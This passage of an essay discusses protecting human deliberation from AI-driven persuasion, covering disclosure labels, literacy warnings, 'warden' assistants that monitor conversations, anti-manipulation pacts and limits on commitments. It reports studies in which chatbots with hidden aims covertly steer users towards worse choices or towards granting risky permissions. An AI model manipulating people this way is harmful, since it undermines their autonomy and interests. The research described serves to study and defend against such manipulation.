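The contest may also require Alice's attention. Another commenter pointed out that competition tends to become stranger and more complicated over time. Suppose Bob's AI proposes merging the two fortunes under rules that nobody has used before. Neither Alice nor her AI can tell whether she would want this, so she has to stop thinking about how to live and consider the merger instead.

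Another problem is that Alice and Bob talk slowly while their AIs compete quickly. At the start, neither knows who will end up richer, so both would gain from promising to respect each other's way of life. If Alice's AI controls 99% of everything before they finish discussing this, she no longer needs the promise. Rushing the agreement would defeat the purpose of the plan, which was to avoid haste. Christiano suggests that they might quickly agree not to look at the result of the contest until they have reached a fuller agreement.

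He expects all this to be messy and doubts that people can completely separate deliberation from competition. The table compares four ways to protect the part of deliberation that involves other people.

| Protection | What it stops | What it costs | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off contact | All persuasion from outside | Learning from outsiders | Leaders who want to keep followers ignorant |
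| AI assistants that screen or rebut messages | Tricks the assistant recognises | False alarms and privacy | Whoever trains or runs the assistant |
| Agreements not to manipulate | Methods that both sides can define and detect | Monitoring, and perhaps some honest persuasion | Whoever writes the definition, or a side that cheats in secret |
| Limits on binding commitments | Permanent results of a passing change of mind | Some useful promises | Whoever decides which promises people may make |

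### Cutting off contact

Alice and Bob could think separately for as long as they like and meet again when they are ready. Bob's messages can't mislead Alice if she never receives them, however clever they are. Alice's and Bob's AIs could keep trading in the meantime.

She also can't learn from him, and meeting again may be difficult. While they were apart, either might have decided to treat the other as an enemy, and the other couldn't easily tell. Christiano mentions some exotic remedies, such as showing each other detailed records of what they did during the separation.

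Separation also leaves Alice alone with the persuaders on her own side. If the Callers' elders forbid members to speak to Keepers, members will hear only what the elders tell them. The elders could call this protecting people's judgment, and might sincerely believe it. A separation that any member can end is harder to abuse, but it protects members less, because a recruiter only has to persuade them to come out.

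### Warnings and labels

The mildest protection is to tell people about the persuader and let them decide what to do. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Such disclosure seems to do little to reduce persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that written messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or not labeled.

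Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in live conversations. They had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for a policy, using facts and hiding its purpose. People who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label moved 13.1 points out of 100 towards the policy, compared with 12.6 for those who saw no label. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of people in every group, including the unlabelled one, said they had been talking to a chatbot.

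A third group saw the label and also the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. They moved only 6.3 points, about half as far. They didn't leave the chat sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages. But this works only if the campaign discloses its real instructions, and a dishonest campaign could publish harmless ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the disclosures.

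Warnings may help protect people even without the persuader's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 American participants that companies or others can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48%, though this was only about 2 points out of 100. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. The study has not been peer reviewed.

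Neither experiment shows that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. People may have discounted everything the chatbot told them. If warnings halve the effect of every argument, they slow a contest between values without changing who wins. Suppose the Callers' entire advantage of 0.05 comes from recruiting and warnings halve it. In the growth model, the Callers would take 184 years to go from 1% of the valley to half, instead of 92. This gives the Keepers more time, but a good creed spreading in the same way would also take twice as long.

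### Assistants that watch the conversation

An AI assistant can point out a persuader's tactics during a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After three exchanges, an interface began marking manipulative wording for about half of them, naming the tactic and explaining what the chatbot might be after. People with the interface moved 3.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people without it. They also rated the chatbot's intentions much lower. But every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how often the interface would lead people to reject honest advice.

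*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second AI that reads a person's conversation with an AI adviser and can send the person private advice but can't block anything. The 120 participants made four decisions with an adviser's help, such as whom to hire and which fund to invest in. The adviser was honest in two of the decisions. In the other two, it secretly tried to steer participants towards a choice that was worse for them or towards granting a risky permission. The manipulation succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. When the adviser was honest, the warden's false alarms made participants 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the appropriate decision.

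Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose someone makes 100 decisions with AI advice, and the adviser is manipulative in 5 of them. At these rates, a warden would prevent about two bad decisions and spoil about eight good ones. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the warden is worth having only when at least one adviser in five is manipulative. This is a rough figure from a small study, and some of the "spoiled" decisions did no harm. For example, when an honest coding assistant asked for access to a folder, people with a warden tended to offer it just the files it needed.

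The investment task shows how a warden might affect values. The honest adviser recommended the fund with the best expected return, which was the participants' stated goal. The warden sometimes treated this as possible manipulation and reinforced people's wish to avoid the worst outcome. How much risk to accept depends partly on what someone cares about, so a tool meant to protect people's judgment can also push it in one direction. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden might treat some value systems as more suspect than others. For example, the warden the Callers favour might flag all praise of the Keepers. A warden also has to read private conversations, though running it on the user's own device would reduce the privacy risk.

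A weaker AI can still help protect people from a stronger one that tries to manipulate them. In simulations where AIs also played the people making decisions, manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a protective AI, or "warden", 13.5% with a weak warden and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. This is encouraging for anyone who can't afford the best model, but each AI playing a person made much more uniform decisions than real people do.

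Alice could consult several assistants with different biases instead of trusting one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies this with a mathematical model of a user who doesn't know which action is best. If the AIs' interests relate to the user's in certain ways, the user can do as well by consulting many differently misaligned AIs as by consulting one that is perfectly aligned. Alice might therefore be better off with assistants from both the Keepers and the Callers than with assistants from only one of them. But the model assumes that what the user wants is fixed, as the economic models of rival persuaders do, so Alice can't use it to decide whether to let a conversation change her values.

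### Agreements not to manipulate

Two rivals could promise each other not to manipulate, and not to race to become clever enough to do it. Christiano suggests that a whole society might adopt such rules, or divide into communities that each have their own. People may need to agree on the rules early, before anyone suspects a rival of manipulating the negotiations.

As in the two-player game, such a pact depends on each side seeing what the other does. Ten thousand private chatbot conversations are much harder to check than a missionary's sermon in the square. To enforce the pact, someone would have to inspect those conversations or the instructions behind them, and inspectors who can read everyone's conversations have power of their own. The rules can also favour one side if the people who define the offence belong to it, as Greece's law on proselytism shows.

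In the comments on Christiano's essay, Dai wrote that a sane civilization would have many people studying how to define manipulation and enforce agreements against it, but he thought almost nobody was doing so. Research on warnings and wardens has grown since, but the researchers choose their own definitions of manipulation and don't address how opposing groups could agree on one.

AI developers have written rules on manipulation for their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude requires it to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. The constitution treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Claude may still write a one-sided essay for a user who asks for one. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, similarly allowed general political persuasion but not content designed to manipulate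 the political views of particular people or groups.

These rules still allow a lot of persuasion. Tailoring added little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so a ban on targeted manipulation would leave most of the measured effect in place. That may be right if the AI's claims are accurate, since there is little reason to ban giving people facts. The companies also disagree about how dangerous persuasion is. In 2025, OpenAI removed it from the list of severe risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. A company can change its rules at any time, and they don't bind someone running a persuasive open model on their own computer.

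### Limits on binding commitments

Persuasion does the most lasting damage when people act on it in ways they can't undo. A woman who joins the Callers after one supper can leave next month, unless she has already signed over her future income and told her AI to ignore her if she changes her mind. One of Christiano's largest concerns about AI after alignment is that people could lock in a mistaken view. He leans towards "paternalistic" limits on some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make easier.

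One possible limit is a waiting period before converts can make binding commitments. In the earlier example of a town, a creed used AI to win 500 converts in a year, of whom about 70 stayed. If converts can irrevocably commit their property on the first evening, the creed keeps control of the property of all 500. If they have to wait a year, it gets only what the remaining 70 still want to give. A waiting period has a great advantage over the other protections because nobody has to decide whether the original conversation was manipulative, but it does nothing about conversions that last.

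Commitments are also useful. Alice and Bob's promise not to manipulate each other is worth little if either can cancel it at will, and the Keepers depend on their land trust. Any limit on commitments therefore needs exceptions, and whoever grants them has power over everyone else's plans. A council run by Callers might rule that the Keepers' trust ties people down unacceptably but that the Callers' own endowments do not.

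### Dai's objection that competition keeps reasoning honest

All these protections would shelter people's thinking from competition, but Dai suggested that people may think as well as they do only because bad thinking puts them at a disadvantage when they compete. Today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment. On his account, they spread mainly through European conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to raise their living standards. Without such pressure, standards might decline, and nobody knows how to prevent that.

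Dai described two ways this could happen. People choose beliefs partly to impress others and show loyalty, as they do with clothes, so standards of reasoning might drift as fashions do. New technology can also disrupt those standards unintentionally, and his examples were cable news and social media. He also asked what would motivate people to think and argue once AI assistants were doing the competing, since people now do much of their thinking and arguing to gain status, win allies and advance their careers.

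Christiano had raised a version of this worry. In a fully decoupled world, people keep their resources no matter how badly they think. Alice might never consider what her resources are for, and Bob's community might have habits of reasoning that lead it to insane conclusions. Normally they would lose out to people who cared more or understood the world better. Christiano admitted that he is often grateful that competition will probably eliminate some bad habits.

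The objection is most convincing for beliefs about how the world works. If the Keepers believe that singing to their crops works better than watering them, their harvest will be poor, and a neighbour who waters will do better. A mistake about whether to leave the neighbours in peace has no such penalty. The answer that spreads is the one that helps a group grow, which in the valley is the Callers' answer, whether or not it is right. Dai's argument is therefore a stronger reason to keep people in contact with practical results than to let the most successful recruiters settle moral questions.

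Christiano suggested keeping some safer kinds of competition. For example, countries could compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. Another option is to restrict people who might otherwise ruin themselves, and lift the restrictions once they show enough competence.

### How much value bad deliberation could destroy

Dai guessed that people's failure to deliberate well would easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. He was thinking of people who never recover from a bad idea or who have their AIs lock one in. Christiano guessed that "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, would destroy about 10%, and "hard" ones another 10%. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. By his figures, sheltering people from competition would therefore lose about 5% of the future's value,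 unless something else prevented the same losses.

Christiano and Dai disagree mainly about whether people recover from bad ideas. Christiano saw little evidence that societies permanently get worse at reasoning, especially when they have secure property and a good standard of living. He thought violence or insecure property played an essential part in many of the apparent cases. Dai replied that nobody can observe the far future, but that he could already see severe decline. He described local policy debates in which people judged arguments by the speaker's race and sex, and acquaintances who were certain that someone had stolen an American election by hacking voting machines. He asked why Christiano was so confident that nearly everyone would eventually give up such beliefs.

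Dai's examples show that sensible people can go badly wrong, but not that they stay wrong for centuries. Christiano's evidence has a similar weakness, because past societies recovered under the competitive pressure that his proposal would remove. Both sets of numbers are informal guesses from a comment thread. Even by Christiano's numbers, the problem would be serious. He rated it about as important as AI alignment and estimated that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

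### Harmful ideas and the need to explore

People protected from every new idea would keep whatever mistakes they started with. *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a memo from January 2024, describes the difficulty with some unusually exact definitions. It compares each value system with the one a person would reach through a perfect process of reflection:

- A value system is good for someone if it is at least half as good as that one, and bad if it is at most 1% as good.
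- It is viral if merely considering it gives the person a more than 50% chance of adopting it permanently.
- It is a trap if it is both viral and bad.

The memo sets two goals for the next billion years. Most people should at some point consider a value system that is good for them, and fewer than half of those people should ever consider a trap. The first goal seems to require a duty to listen to promising new ideas, but the second requires people to ignore some of them.

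Some invented numbers show when the goals of meeting good value systems and avoiding traps conflict. Suppose people come across value systems at random, and one in ten is good while one in a hundred is a trap. After considering 20 of them, 88% of people have met a good one and only 18% have met a trap, so both goals are met comfortably. If good value systems are as rare as traps, at one in a hundred, people who consider about 69 have an even chance of meeting a good one and the same chance of meeting a trap. Changing how many they consider doesn't help in that case, so they would need a way to recognise traps without considering them.

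Nobody knows whether traps exist. Christianity and Islam, which the memo cites as evidence that viral value systems exist, fall far short of its definition, because most people who hear a missionary don't convert and many people raised as Christians later leave. The memo's better argument is that a superintelligent AI could search for viral ideas by testing them on simulated people, and that humans have explored only a tiny fraction of possible ideas. A value system with a rule against considering any other would be especially hard to escape if technology let its holders obey that rule perfectly.

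One proposed defence is to have an AI simulate a person considering an argument and examine what happens in the simulated brain. If the simulated person becomes convinced by following the reasoning, the argument passes. If the argument seems to exploit a flaw in the brain, the AI flags it before any real person hears it. This would require a far better understanding of brains than anyone has, and someone would still have to decide which causes of belief count as good reasons.

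The memo also suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that any good value system must have a certain property. Alice could prove to Bob that her new value system has this property without telling him what the system is, so he wouldn't risk catching a viral idea. This could work for a property they can state precisely, such as never permitting torture, but it is hard to see how it could work for a property like being worth living by.

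Another suggestion is to try many ways of reflecting in different parts of the universe. Even if 90% of these attempts ended in traps and 10% in good values, trade between the resulting societies might leave the good values 90% satisfied. This would require the trapped societies to want different things from the good ones and to be willing to trade. A society that wanted to convert everyone to its creed might refuse.

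### The danger of too much control

Some of these protections would need a powerful authority to enforce them. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith compared attempts to suppress more competitive values with the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He warned that people who call for control tend to imagine the version they would like best and may get a much worse one. That version could be totalitarian, or merely incompetent and stagnant, with established groups keeping newcomers out as guilds and monopolies do. Growth, discovery and experiment could end. He also doubts that anyone has the foresight to control competition for long, since it happens within institutions as well as between them.

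He still thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least from values that seek only growth and power. Coordination alone can't stop a contest if the winner wants it to continue. Unlimited competition might also gradually remove leisure, beauty, concern for the weak and even consciousness, if each made its holders slightly less efficient. He isn't certain, because some of these things may prove useful to any intelligent creature. But he thinks a very bad outcome is plausible enough that people shouldn't simply let the contest run. Societies may also need similar controls for other reasons, such as keeping people from building weapons that could destroy everything.

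Carlsmith's case for control is strongest against values that would take over by force or speed, and weaker against a creed that spreads by persuasion. A warden that Alice chooses and can switch off gives nobody much power over her, and a waiting period limits only her irreversible decisions. A ban on contact with the Callers would give the valley council control over what everyone hears. But the people who most need protection may refuse the milder kinds. The lonely widower would probably switch off a warden that kept criticising the chatbot he confides in. If the council forced him to leave it on, he would have a second persuader in his house, one he couldn't turn off.
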